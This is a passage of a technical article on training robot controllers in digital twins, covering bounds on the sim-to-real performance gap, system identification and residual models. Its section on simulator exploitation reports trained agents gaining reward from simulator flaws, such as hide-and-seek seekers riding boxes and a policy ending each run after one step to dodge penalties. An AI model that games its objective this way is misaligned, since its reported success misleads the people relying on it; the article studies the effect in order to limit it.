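| Simulation | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera, game pauses | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Full physical system | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The simulation-trained agent's performance gap was thus about 11.6, almost its entire score in simulation. Its regret was at least 0.47, the difference between its score of 0.02 on the physical system and the 0.49 scored by the agent trained there. The true regret is probably larger, since an average human scores 1 and the agent trained on the physical system is unlikely to have found the best policy. Still, no agent scored close to 11.6 on the physical system, so much of the performance gap may be due to the task being harder there.

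The second set-up isolated the perception gap, because the rules and timing of the game were the same as in simulation. The camera image was somewhat distorted, darker and blurred, with shifted colours. According to Zhou and colleagues, a person could still play from it, but the agent's score fell to roughly that of random play. They tested only one game and one learning algorithm, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks.

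### The simulation lemma

If engineers know how large the errors in a twin are, they can calculate an upper limit on the performance gap. The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in a 2002 paper on exploration.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the twin's next-state distribution and the real one, in any state. Let e be the largest error in the expected reward. Finally, let Δ be the largest difference, over all states, between the value of a policy in the twin and its value on the real system. Three things contribute to Δ:

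1. The immediate reward is wrong by at most e.
2. The twin puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Each such mistake costs at most a whole return, 1/(1 − γ), one step later. The contribution is at most γδ/(1 − γ).
3. The twin's value for the next state can be wrong by up to Δ, also one step later. The contribution is at most γΔ.

Together,

Δ ≤ e + γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

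Δ ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

The squared term makes the limit very large when γ is close to 1. If γ = 0.99, the rewards are correct and 1 per cent of the probability is misplaced at each step, the lemma limits the performance gap only to 99, out of a possible return of 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the lemma's usual derivation overstates how errors build up. It adds the full per-step error, δ, at every step, even though some of the probability has already been misplaced. If δ is 1 per cent, the misplaced probability would reach an impossible 200 per cent after 200 steps.

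Lobel and Parr instead calculate how much probability the twin and the real system still have in common. At least a share 1 − δ of this overlap remains after each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With δ = 0.01, that is 13 per cent after 200 steps, and the misplaced share is at most 87 per cent. Within the overlap, rewards differ by at most e, and outside it by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

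Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

In the example, this limit is 49.75, about half the old one. The two are close only when the errors are small:

| Probability misplaced per step | Old limit on the performance gap | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.90 | 9.01 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.75 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.83 |

These figures are for γ = 0.99, correct rewards and a maximum return of 100.

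No formula that uses only γ, δ and e can give a tighter limit. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example, which one can picture as a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing after it breaks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine's return is 100 in the twin, where it never breaks. The real machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking permanently at each step, so its return is 50.25, a difference of 49.75. The return roughly halves because discounting at 0.99 has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance that the run ends at each step, and the risk of breakdown roughly doubles that chance.

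Even a tight limit describes the worst case, and the performance gap is smaller in most systems. For the heated tank, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.4. The reward depends on whether the tank ends up warm, so the expected reward is also wrong by up to 0.4. The old lemma gives a limit of 40 on a return that cannot exceed 10. The tight version gives 8.70, and the actual gap is 3.44.

### Why the limit on regret is twice as large

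The simulation lemma compares one policy in two places. Regret compares two policies on the real system: the best one there, π*, and the one that training in the twin produced, π̂. Adding and subtracting their returns in the twin splits the regret into three parts:

Regret = [J_real(π*) − J_twin(π*)] + [J_twin(π*) − J_twin(π̂)] + [J_twin(π̂) − J_real(π̂)]

The middle part is at most zero if π̂ is the best policy in the twin. Each of the other two parts compares one policy's performance in the twin and in the real system, so the simulation lemma bounds each by Δ. The regret is therefore at most 2Δ. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three-part argument.

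For the tank, the three parts are 0, −2.75 and 3.44, which add up to a regret of 0.69. The first is zero because the twin's estimate for always heating is correct. The second is −2.75 because the learned policy beats always heating by 2.75 in the twin, and the third is 3.44 because the twin overestimates the learned policy by that much. The regret could approach 2Δ only if the twin underestimated the best policy and overestimated a bad one by similar amounts, so that the two looked about equally good in the twin.

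If a twin misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step and γ = 0.99, Lobel and Parr's improved bound still allows a regret of 99.5 out of 100, so it guarantees practically nothing about the policy the twin produces.

Training also rarely finds the best policy in the twin, and when it doesn't, the middle part can be positive. *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) accounts for this by bounding the regret by a weighted sum of two terms: the mismatch between the twin and the network, and the policy's shortfall in the twin. More training can reduce only the second term.

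### Nearly deterministic machines

Total variation works well for a tank with two states, but poorly for a machine whose state is a precise number. Suppose the twin predicts that the water will be 57.30 °C in the next minute and the real tank reaches 57.31 °C, with hardly any randomness in either. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the twin had predicted 20 °C. With γ = 0.99, the old lemma gives a limit of 9,900 and the tight one gives a limit of 99 out of 100. Most robots and many industrial machines have the same problem, so the limits above are nearly useless for them however good the twin is.

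The *Wasserstein distance* takes the size of the error into account. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which in this example is 0.01 °C. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two measures on a system that moves by c₁ in a random direction, while its model moves by c₂. The total variation distance is 1 whenever the two sets of outcomes do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, so it shrinks as the model improves. Because the Wasserstein distance takes longer to compute, *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* also offers a version of its bound based on total variation for large networks.

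A small error in the next state matters little only if it stays small. Asadi and colleagues describe how much an error can grow with a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. If each step can multiply an existing error by up to K and add a new error of up to ε, the total error after n steps is at most ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). With K = 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε. With K = 1.1, it can reach 1,164ε after 50 steps. Existing errors shrink in a model of a tank settling towards room temperature, but grow in a model of a pole balancing on its end.

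Timor and colleagues extended this approach to rewards that are also inaccurate. They studied agents that train in a learned world model, but the mathematics only compares two decision processes and applies equally to a twin. Their limit on the performance gap is

e/(1 − γ) + ε · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ]

Here ε is the largest distance between the twin's next state and the real one, and e is again the largest error in the reward. L_f, L_r and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. The factor L_f(1 + L_π) replaces K because a difference in state also leads the policy to choose a different action, which can make the states differ further.

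Suppose the tank's reward is 1 at 60 °C and falls by 0.1 for each degree above or below that, down to 0, so L_r = 0.1. Let L_f be 0.8, and let the policy change the heater's power by at most 0.1 kW per degree, so L_π = 0.1. With γ = 0.99, correct rewards and an error of 0.01 °C per step, the limit is 0.85 out of a maximum return of 100. The version based on total variation gave 99 for the same error.

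This improvement depends on the strong assumptions that the dynamics are deterministic and that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. In the example, the product is 0.87. If the policy changed the power by 0.3 kW per degree instead of 0.1, the product would be 1.03 and the result would no longer apply. An ordinary thermostat fails the condition because it jumps from full power to zero at a single temperature, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Contact causes similar jumps in the dynamics, for example when a foot either catches the edge of a step or just misses it.

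The formula also treats every reaction of the policy as a source of further error, although feedback in a real control system usually reduces error. If a tank is slightly warmer than the twin predicted, a policy that heats less when the water is warmer brings it back towards the prediction. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on multi-agent control, accounts for such corrections by measuring the error in the next state after a feedback controller has acted. If that error is at most ε on average, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the value function in simulation, the gap is at most γLε/(1 − γ), by the same reasoning as the simulation lemma.

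The Breakout experiment suggests that trained neural networks can be far from smooth. The camera changed the images only modestly, but the agent lost almost all of its score. If small changes in the input can change the chosen action this much, L_π is very large, and a small error in the twin does little to guarantee similar performance in the real system.

Even where the assumptions hold, the limit is usually loose. Timor and colleagues compared it with the actual performance gap in 525 artificial test cases, and the gap never exceeded the limit. In the median case, the limit was about 29 times the actual gap for a standard family of control problems with linear dynamics, and about 286 times for a set of synthetic problems. In the closest case, the actual gap was 99.95 per cent of the limit.

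## How trained policies exploit errors in the twin

The simulation lemma limits the performance gap for every policy, trained or not. Training adds another problem because it searches for the policy with the highest return in the twin. A policy can score highly there because it is good or because the twin overestimates its return, so training tends to select a policy whose return is overestimated. Researchers use the term *simulator exploitation* when an agent gains reward through behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. The term does not imply that the agent knows about the error.

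### Choosing the best of ten controllers

Suppose ten controllers for a machine would each earn a return of 100 on the real system. The twin's estimate of each return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5, so each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

The engineers pick the controller with the highest return in the twin. On average, that return is 107.7, because the largest of ten such errors lies about 1.54 standard deviations above zero. On the machine, the controller earns 100. With more candidates, the best-looking one is overrated by more:

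| Number of controllers | Average overestimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less value than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

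Longer tests in the twin don't help, because the twin makes the same error about a controller in every rollout.

In this example the performance gap is 7.7, but the regret is zero because all ten controllers are equally good. Usually the candidates differ. If their real returns also varied with a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking controller would score 10.9 above the average in the twin, and half of that would be error. Its real return would be 5.4 above the average, while the best of the ten would be 7.7 above it, so the regret would be about 2.3.

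The table simplifies reinforcement learning. Two neural networks with nearly the same weights behave alike, and the twin's error is about the same for both, so a million small updates are not equivalent to a million independent draws. On the other hand, each update moves the policy towards a higher return in the twin, including any part of that return that comes from errors, whereas the table assumes that candidates are drawn at random.

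### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this overestimate a formula. They describe uncertainty about the real system by a range of simulator versions with different masses, friction coefficients, delays and so on. Let ξ stand for the parameters of one version and J(π, ξ) for the return of policy π in it. Training draws n versions at random and maximizes the average return over them:

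Ĵₙ(π) = [ J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ) ] / n

The *simulation optimization bias* is

E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max E[ J(π, ξ) ]

where each maximum is over all policies and E is the average over random draws of ξ. The first term is the return that training reports, on average. The second is the best average return that any one policy can achieve over the whole range of versions.

The bias is never negative. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, such as the maximum, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The proof is short. Let π* be the best policy over the whole range. For any draw of n versions,

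max Ĵₙ(π) ≥ Ĵₙ(π*)

because π* is one of the policies that the maximum covers. Averaging both sides over all possible draws turns the left side into the first term of the bias and the right side into the second. Muratore and colleagues call the bias "always positive", but it is zero if π* is also a best policy for every draw.

Suppose a factory has many two-state heated tanks. With the heater off, a warm tank stays warm with probability 0.7 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. Engineers pick one tank at random, measure it exactly, and train a policy in its twin for use on all the tanks. If they picked a well-insulated tank, the policy switches the heater off when the tank is warm, and the twin predicts a return of 6.79 from a warm start. If they picked a poorly insulated one, the policy always heats, and the twin predicts 6.00. The average prediction is 6.39, but the best single policy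 that sees only whether a tank is cold or warm averages 6.05 over all the tanks, so the bias is 0.34. This bias arises even with exact measurement and a random choice of tank, because each policy is fitted to the tank that the engineers happened to measure.

Muratore and colleagues also prove that the bias cannot grow as n increases. With more versions in training, a policy is less able to do well by suiting only a few of them. But adding versions only helps with errors that differ between them. If every version leaves out the battery, a policy can exploit its absence in all of them.

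### Exploited physics engines

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents trained with PPO to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the playing area.

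The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers found one. They climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that held on to the box it stood on moved the box too. The flaw had been there from the start, so a long period of sensible behaviour is weak evidence that a simulator has no exploitable errors.

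*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another exploit from the same project. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at a specific angle, and the physics engine let the ramps pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

Any method that keeps the highest-scoring candidates can find such errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator computed motion with Euler's method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements but not for very fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly and gained speed from the numerical error. In another experiment, creatures shrank to a few cells because the simulator used larger, less accurate time steps for small creatures.

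Learned simulators have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever shooting fireballs, which doesn't work in the real game. The controller also received the network's internal state as input, which made the network easier to manipulate.

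### Accurate simulators and falling robots

An audit from November 2026 shows how accurate the simulator was overall, which none of these examples does. The audit concerns ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained neural networks to predict the robot's next state, then used PPO to train policies inside them. Such a network is called a world model, but it serves as a twin here because the agent uses it only for practice.

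In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the system from the code, trained network and recording that Li and colleagues had released. The recording covers 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps, of simulated trotting on flat ground. Singh trained new simulators on part of it and tested them on the rest. With the better training method, which trained the network to predict from its own predictions, the simulators' joint angles were off by 3.4 degrees over two seconds.

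Singh then trained a policy in each of three rebuilt simulators and tested the policies in a separate model of the robot, built by hand in the physics engine MuJoCo. The robot fell in every test run under all three policies. Their returns in their own simulators had been 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the network that Li and colleagues had released had a return of only 2.07 in that network, but the robot fell in just 10 per cent of its test runs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the released network supports a penalty for uncertain predictions and the three rebuilt ones did not.

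Much of the failure comes from the recording, in which the robot never falls. A network trained on it therefore has no falls to learn from. At most 0.2 per cent of the runs inside the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall. When Singh gave these simulators the true history up to 0.2 seconds before a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases. The policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the policy that Li and colleagues had released. Tests on held-out recordings could not reveal the problem, because those recordings also contained only good walking.

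More varied data did not solve the problem. Singh generated six million steps in the MuJoCo model, including noisy and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. One predicted the MuJoCo model's physics better than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But the policy from Li and colleagues, which walks well in the MuJoCo model, fell in 39 per cent of runs inside this simulator and never fell inside the released network. Singh attributes part of the problem to mistakes in training the new simulators, which had poorly scaled state variables and too few updates.

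Singh also trained 18 copies of the released network briefly on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them no longer walked. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to cause this. Simulators with more accurate short predictions tended to produce worse policies. Singh ranked the simulators more reliably by taking a policy already known to walk, running it in each one and measuring how well it followed commands. This ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. However, the test may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original network, and engineers building their first twin don't have a walking policy to run.

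The audit shows that a simulator can predict recorded motion well and still be useless for training. It does not prove that the policies would fall on a real ANYmal, because no policy ran on hardware and the MuJoCo model is also a simulator. The audit covers only one robot and one gait, and the policies had only 500 rounds of training.

### Why the agent cannot correct for this

A model-free learning rule includes no check for physically impossible behavior, such as a simulated robot gait that a person would distrust on sight. The agent therefore cannot give less weight to reward from the unreliable parts of a twin unless engineers build that adjustment into its training.

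Engineers can improve the twin. For instance, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes fitting it against policies that expose its largest errors. Engineers can also leave the twin unchanged and limit how far training can exploit it, by changing when training stops, the agent's reward or the actions it can take.

### Stopping by estimated bias

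Muratore and colleagues designed an algorithm called SPOTA that stops training once a policy no longer seems to depend on the particular simulator versions it trained in. They cannot compute the simulation optimization bias directly, so they estimate a related quantity, the *optimality gap*: how far a policy's average return falls short of the best possible average over all versions. The algorithm works as follows:

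1. It draws a set of simulator versions and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in the reference policy's own versions, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and records the difference in return.
4. From these differences, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the optimality gap. If the limit is below a threshold, training ends. Otherwise, the algorithm starts again with more versions.

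If a reference policy does much better than the candidate in the new versions, the candidate was probably overfitted to the old ones.

The researchers tested SPOTA on two real devices, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained with PPO in a single version of the simulator solved both tasks there, but on the real devices they failed in 38 of 40 ball runs and all 10 pole runs. SPOTA's policies mostly succeeded without further training.

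This is good evidence for training on many versions of a simulator, known as domain randomization, but not for the stopping rule. EPOpt, which also trains on many versions but has no such rule, transferred in most cases too. To isolate the rule's effect, the researchers would have had to compare SPOTA with the same training stopped at other times.

The rule also takes a lot of computation, because every round requires training all the reference policies as well as the candidate. Its estimate applies to the real system only if the range of simulator versions includes that system, so a policy with a low estimated gap can still do worse than expected in reality. All the policies did worse on the real cart than in simulation, and Muratore and colleagues suspect a worn plastic gear that no version of their simulator included.

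### Penalties for uncertainty

Li and colleagues put the discount into the reward. Their simulator contains five predictors that start from different random weights. The predictors tend to agree on situations that are common in the training data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The agent receives

r̃ = r − λu

where r is the ordinary reward, u measures how much the predictors disagree, and λ sets the size of the penalty. PPO needs no changes, because it treats the reduced reward like any other.

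With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high returns in the learned simulator, but outside it they collided or failed to walk. The robot walked with λ at 1, and stood still or barely moved at 2 or more. Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of data from a real ANYmal D and ran it on the robot.

A λ that suits one simulator may not suit another. Singh found that the disagreement ranks errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps ahead, but greatly understates their size. To cover 68 per cent of the actual errors, as a well-calibrated standard deviation would, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step ahead and 31 times larger at 100 steps. A larger λ can make up for a constant factor but not for one that grows during a run. The disagreement is too small partly because the five predictors share most of their network, so they make many of the same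 errors.

In the simulators that Singh trained from scratch, the predictors disagreed more than those in the released network. In one of them, the penalty at λ = 1 was larger than any reward the agent could earn by walking, so the policy learned to avoid further penalties by ending each run after one step. Another simulator with five predictors, trained on the original recording, produced one policy that stood still and one that always fell.

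The penalty works only where the predictors' outputs differ. Engineers could apply the same idea to a physics engine by running copies with different friction values, but the penalty would miss errors caused by anything that all the copies leave out.

### Restricting the commands of a robotic fish

Engineers can also keep the agent out of situations where they expect the twin to be wrong. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, did this with a soft robotic fish. One motor pulls two tendons that bend its tail from side to side.

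An accurate simulation of the water would have been too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers used a simple model in which the force depends only on how fast the body is moving at that moment, with no wake. In this model, thrust grows with the square of the tail's speed:

v = A · 2πf  and  thrust ∝ v²

Here A is the size of the stroke and f is its frequency. A 30-degree stroke once a second gives the same v as a 5-degree stroke six times a second, so the model predicts the same thrust for both. In real water the thrust differs, because it depends on the vortices that a fish's tail sheds.

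When the policy controlled the motor angle directly, training in the simulator led to a small, fast flutter. The researchers had fitted the water model only to tail beats of 1 to 4 Hz, so they had no evidence that it was accurate for the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't solve the problem, because the policy could reach the same speed with smaller, more frequent strokes.

They therefore placed a *trajectory generator* between the policy and the motor. The policy, trained with SAC, chooses six numbers: a frequency, a central angle and four coefficients that set the shape of the stroke. The generator turns these into a smooth, repeating motion. The frequency was capped at 4 Hz during training. The motion also has a component at twice the chosen frequency, which could exceed the cap, but in simulation 97 per cent of the power in the tail's velocity stayed below 4 Hz, compared with 44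 per cent under direct control.

The finished policy ran on the real fish in an outdoor pool with no further training. It came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs and in 5 of 8 runs where the researchers disturbed the fish or the water. It came within 20 centimetres in 13 of the undisturbed runs and 7 of the disturbed ones. The fish beat its tail about 1.3 times a second. It also followed a target that a person moved by hand, although training had used only fixed targets.

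Maloney and colleagues conclude that the transfer depended on the restricted commands, not on the simulator's accuracy, but they did not test this. They never ran a policy with direct control on the fish, so it is unknown whether the flutter would have failed in real water, as they expect. They also did not test whether a better water model would have made the restriction unnecessary. Their comparison in simulation was not controlled either, because the policies had trained with different water and motor models. The policy that swam in the pool had also trained with varied masses, tail stiffness and water forces, which may explain part of its success.

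Another result from the pool complicates their explanation, because the real fish probably left the tested range at times and still swam to many of its targets. The generator's limit in the pool was mistakenly 6 Hz instead of 4, and only about 62 per cent of the measured velocity power was below 4 Hz. The researchers consider this a low estimate because of how they sampled the motor angle. Correcting for the wrong limit raises it to 77 per cent.

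The restriction also made the fish less agile. It missed all four targets between 90 and 120 degrees to the side, and it completed a clean figure of eight in only one of ten attempts. Both tasks needed tighter turns than the generator allowed.

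## Building a digital twin and correcting it with measurements

Penalties and restricted commands limit the harm a twin's errors can cause. Engineers can also reduce the errors through the way they build the twin and by fitting it to measurements of the real system.

### Equations, logged data and scans

The traditional way to build a twin is to write down physical equations. For the heated tank, a simple one is

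T′ = T + gP − ℓ(T − 20)

Here T is the water temperature in °C, T′ is the temperature a minute later, and P is the heater's power in kilowatts. The constant g is the number of degrees that one kilowatt adds in a minute. The tank's surroundings are at 20 °C, and each minute the tank loses a fraction ℓ of the difference between its temperature and theirs. With values for g and ℓ, the equation predicts T′ for any temperature and power, including combinations nobody has tried.

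To build a digital twin of a robot, engineers enter the shape, mass and joints of each part, and a physics engine solves the equations of motion. The twin is inaccurate where these equations simplify too much. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most engines treat parts as perfectly rigid, although real parts bend and vibrate under load. Engines also simplify the contact between two surfaces to a few points or stiff springs, which can make a grasp unstable or create forces that don't exist in reality.

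Engineers can instead train a neural network on logged data to predict the next state from the current state and action. The network needs no equations and can reproduce effects that nobody has modelled, but it is reliable only near its training data, as Singh found in the ANYmal audit.

Many twins combine the two, using equations for what physics describes well and a network for the rest. *KlaskTron* (2026), which presents a robotic version of a two-player table game, does this for the motors. The researchers recorded 12.5 minutes of circles, diagonals and straight sweeps on the real machine, then trained a small network to predict the next velocity from the last ten commands and velocities. The network replaced the ideal motor in the simulator and captured the real motors' delay and acceleration limits. *NeuralActuator* (2026) lists similar hybrids, including a learned model of each joint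 of the ANYmal robot and a learned contact model inside a rigid-body simulator.

A twin of a kitchen or a workbench also needs the objects in it, which engineers can build from photographs or video. Software reconstructs surfaces from several views and generates images from new camera positions. Some newer methods produce a complete 3D shape from a single picture, so the back of the object is a guess based on other objects. The software must also work out which parts can move. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that this is hard if nobody moves them during the recording, for example if a drawer stays shut.

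A scan doesn't show how heavy a box is or how easily it slides. World Labs' account of its own reconstruction software, *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), lists weight and friction among the uncertain quantities and says that simple models cannot fully capture how cables and packaging deform. In a demonstration, the company played one fixed sequence of actions in the twin and on a real two-armed robot packing a box, and the objects' movements closely matched.

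According to *R2S-Eval* (2026), a slightly wrong starting position in such a replay can change the moment of contact, so that an action sequence that worked in reality fails in the twin. The researchers therefore shift the object by up to a centimetre, rotate it and try again, for at most eight attempts. This makes a successful replay weaker evidence that the twin is accurate, because the search accepts any nearby position that happens to work.

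### System identification step by step

Most twins contain numbers that no drawing or scan supplies exactly. System identification estimates them from measurements:

1. Engineers choose the parameters to estimate. In *REALM* (2025), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, these were the friction and armature of the joints. Armature is the extra resistance to acceleration that comes from a motor's spinning rotor.
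2. They *excite* the real system, meaning that they run commands that make the effects of these parameters visible. They record the states and actions.
3. They replay the recorded actions in the twin.
4. They search for the parameter values that minimize the mismatch between the replay and the recording.

Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, write the last step as

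θ̂ = the θ that minimizes Σ ‖ f(sₜ, aₜ; θ) − sₜ₊₁ ‖²

where θ is the list of parameters, f is the twin's prediction of the next state, and sₜ₊₁ is the recorded one. For an equation as simple as the tank's, ordinary least squares gives the answer directly. For a physics engine, Shin and colleagues use a search method called CMA-ES. It draws a group of candidate parameter lists at random, runs the twin with each, moves the random distribution towards the candidates with the smallest mismatch and repeats. It needs only the twin's outputs, so it also works where contact makes the equations hard to differentiate.

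This formula restarts the twin from the recorded state at every step, which requires measuring the full state. A walking robot's own sensors don't measure its position or its speed over the ground. Engineers without a motion-capture system can start the replay once and let it run, but small differences then grow until the twin's motion is out of sync with the robot's, even if the parameters are nearly right.

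Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, avoid this by ignoring the order of events. They compare how often each joint takes each position and velocity, and how often the policy issues each command, in the simulator and in the recordings. They tested this on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with known friction and armature. Without noise, the usual step-by-step comparison recovered the true values almost exactly. With the strongest noise and a random time shift in the recordings, its estimates from joint data were off by 86 per cent on average, compared with 19 per cent for the estimates from distributions.

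### How one parameter absorbs another's error

A twin can reproduce a recording closely and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose the real tank has g = 0.4 and ℓ = 0.1, and a controller holds it at 60 °C with 10 kW. Each minute the heater adds 4 °C and the tank loses 4 °C to its surroundings. In a twin with g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.05, the heater adds 2 °C and the tank loses 2 °C, so the twin also predicts a constant 60 °C. Years of steady operation would not reveal the error. But when the heater switches off, the real tank cools to 56 °C in a minute and the twin only to 58 °C, so an agent trained in the twin would learn to leave the heater off for too long.

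Shin and colleagues derive a formula for this effect, using a mass that moves against damping. The tank's equation has the same form, so the formula gives

error in g = error in ℓ × Σ P(T − 20) / Σ P²

on average. In steady operation at 60 °C, the ratio is (10 × 40) / 10² = 4, and an error of −0.05 in ℓ produces an error of −0.2 in g. Running the tank hotter doesn't help, since the ratio is 4 at every steady temperature.

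Two one-minute tests are enough to estimate the parameters separately. Heating the tank at 10 kW from 20 °C raises its temperature by 4 °C, which gives g alone because the tank is not yet losing heat. With the heater off, the tank cools by 4 °C from 60 °C, which gives ℓ alone. The product P(T − 20) is zero in both tests, so neither estimate affects the other.

Shin and colleagues measure this separation with a quantity called the *Schur complement*. For g, it is

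S = [ Σ P² − (Σ P(T − 20))² / Σ (T − 20)² ] / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The first term is the information about g that the recording would contain if ℓ were known. The second is the part that the uncertainty about ℓ removes. For each minute of steady operation, the bracket is 100 − 400²/1,600 = 0. For the two short tests together, it is 100.

A robot has dozens of parameters, too many to design a separate test for each by hand, so Shin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for a sequence of commands in which every parameter has a distinct effect at some point. They tested it in simulation, where they knew the true values. For a Go2 with 50 unknown parameters, the average error was 7.3 per cent of the search range, compared with 10.3 per cent for the best earlier method and 11.2 per cent for ordinary walking commands.

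They also trained a policy in each identified twin and ran it in the target simulator. The robot fell in 0.7 per cent of runs when the twin was identified using their commands, 2.6 per cent when it was identified using ordinary walking commands, and 22.4 per cent without any identification. Most of the benefit thus came from identifying the parameters at all, and the choice of commands added a smaller amount.

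The gain on a real robot was smaller. Shin and colleagues estimated 60 parameters of a K1 humanoid, which reduced the twin's prediction error on new recordings by 14.4 per cent. Using ordinary commands instead reduced it by 11.9 per cent. Control of the robot improved little, which they suggest may be because its onboard sensors reveal too few parameters. Another likely reason is that a real robot differs from the twin in ways that no choice of parameters can reproduce, whereas the target in simulation differed only in its parameters.

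### What identification cannot find

Some parameters have no effect that the sensors can detect. Shin and colleagues left out the K1's body mass and centre of mass because they had no motion capture. Other parameters have no effect in the recorded situations. Data from a robot arm contain no information about the friction of a cabinet handle until the arm touches the handle, and it may need a reasonable policy to reach it.

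Du, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer*, dealt with this by alternating between training the policy and tuning the simulator. To make the estimation easier, their network uses camera images of the real system to predict only whether each simulator parameter is too high or too low, and the software then adjusts each parameter slightly to correct it. In simulated tests, this worked at least as well as a network that predicted the values themselves. Du and colleagues also note that identified systems need retuning over time.

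Identification also fails when the cause of the error is not one of the parameters being adjusted. Dao and Fern added a spring to one leg joint of the target robot in simulation and tried to reproduce its effect by adjusting the joint's friction and armature. No values fit, and the policies trained in the resulting twins did far worse than the original policy.

The simulator settings that best fit a recording may not suit the task. *X2Real* (2026) warns that the controller settings that most closely reproduce a robot arm's movements may not be best for handling objects, because contact also depends on the objects and on forces missing from the recording. Engineers often randomize the parameters they can't identify from measurements.

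### Learned corrections to outputs and actions

If the equations leave out a mechanism, engineers can keep the simulator and train a network to correct it. Such a network is called a *residual model* because it learns only the remaining difference between simulator and reality. It can correct the simulator's outputs,

s′ = f(s, a) + Δ(s, a)

or its input actions,

s′ = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Suppose a worn heater delivers only 8 kW when the agent commands 10 kW. An output correction subtracts 0.8 °C from the predicted temperature. An action correction subtracts 2 kW from the command before it enters the tank's equation, which then gives the same temperature as the output correction.

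An output correction can represent any error, but it can also produce impossible states, such as a foot below the floor. An action correction passes through the simulator's physics, which rules out many such states, but it can represent only errors that some action could cause. If an open lid lets extra heat escape while the heater is off, no possible power setting can reproduce that heat loss in the simulator.

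Both kinds rely on recent observations to determine which correction is needed, as *World Translation* (2026) points out. A network that receives only the last three readings cannot account for a motor that has been warming up for ten minutes.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained an action correction for the Unitree G1 humanoid:

1. A policy trained in simulation runs on the real robot while motion capture records the result.
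2. The simulator starts from a recorded state and replays the recorded actions, with a correction added to each. PPO trains the correction, with a reward for matching the recorded motion and a penalty for large corrections.
3. The researchers freeze the correction, build it into the simulator and train the policy further there.
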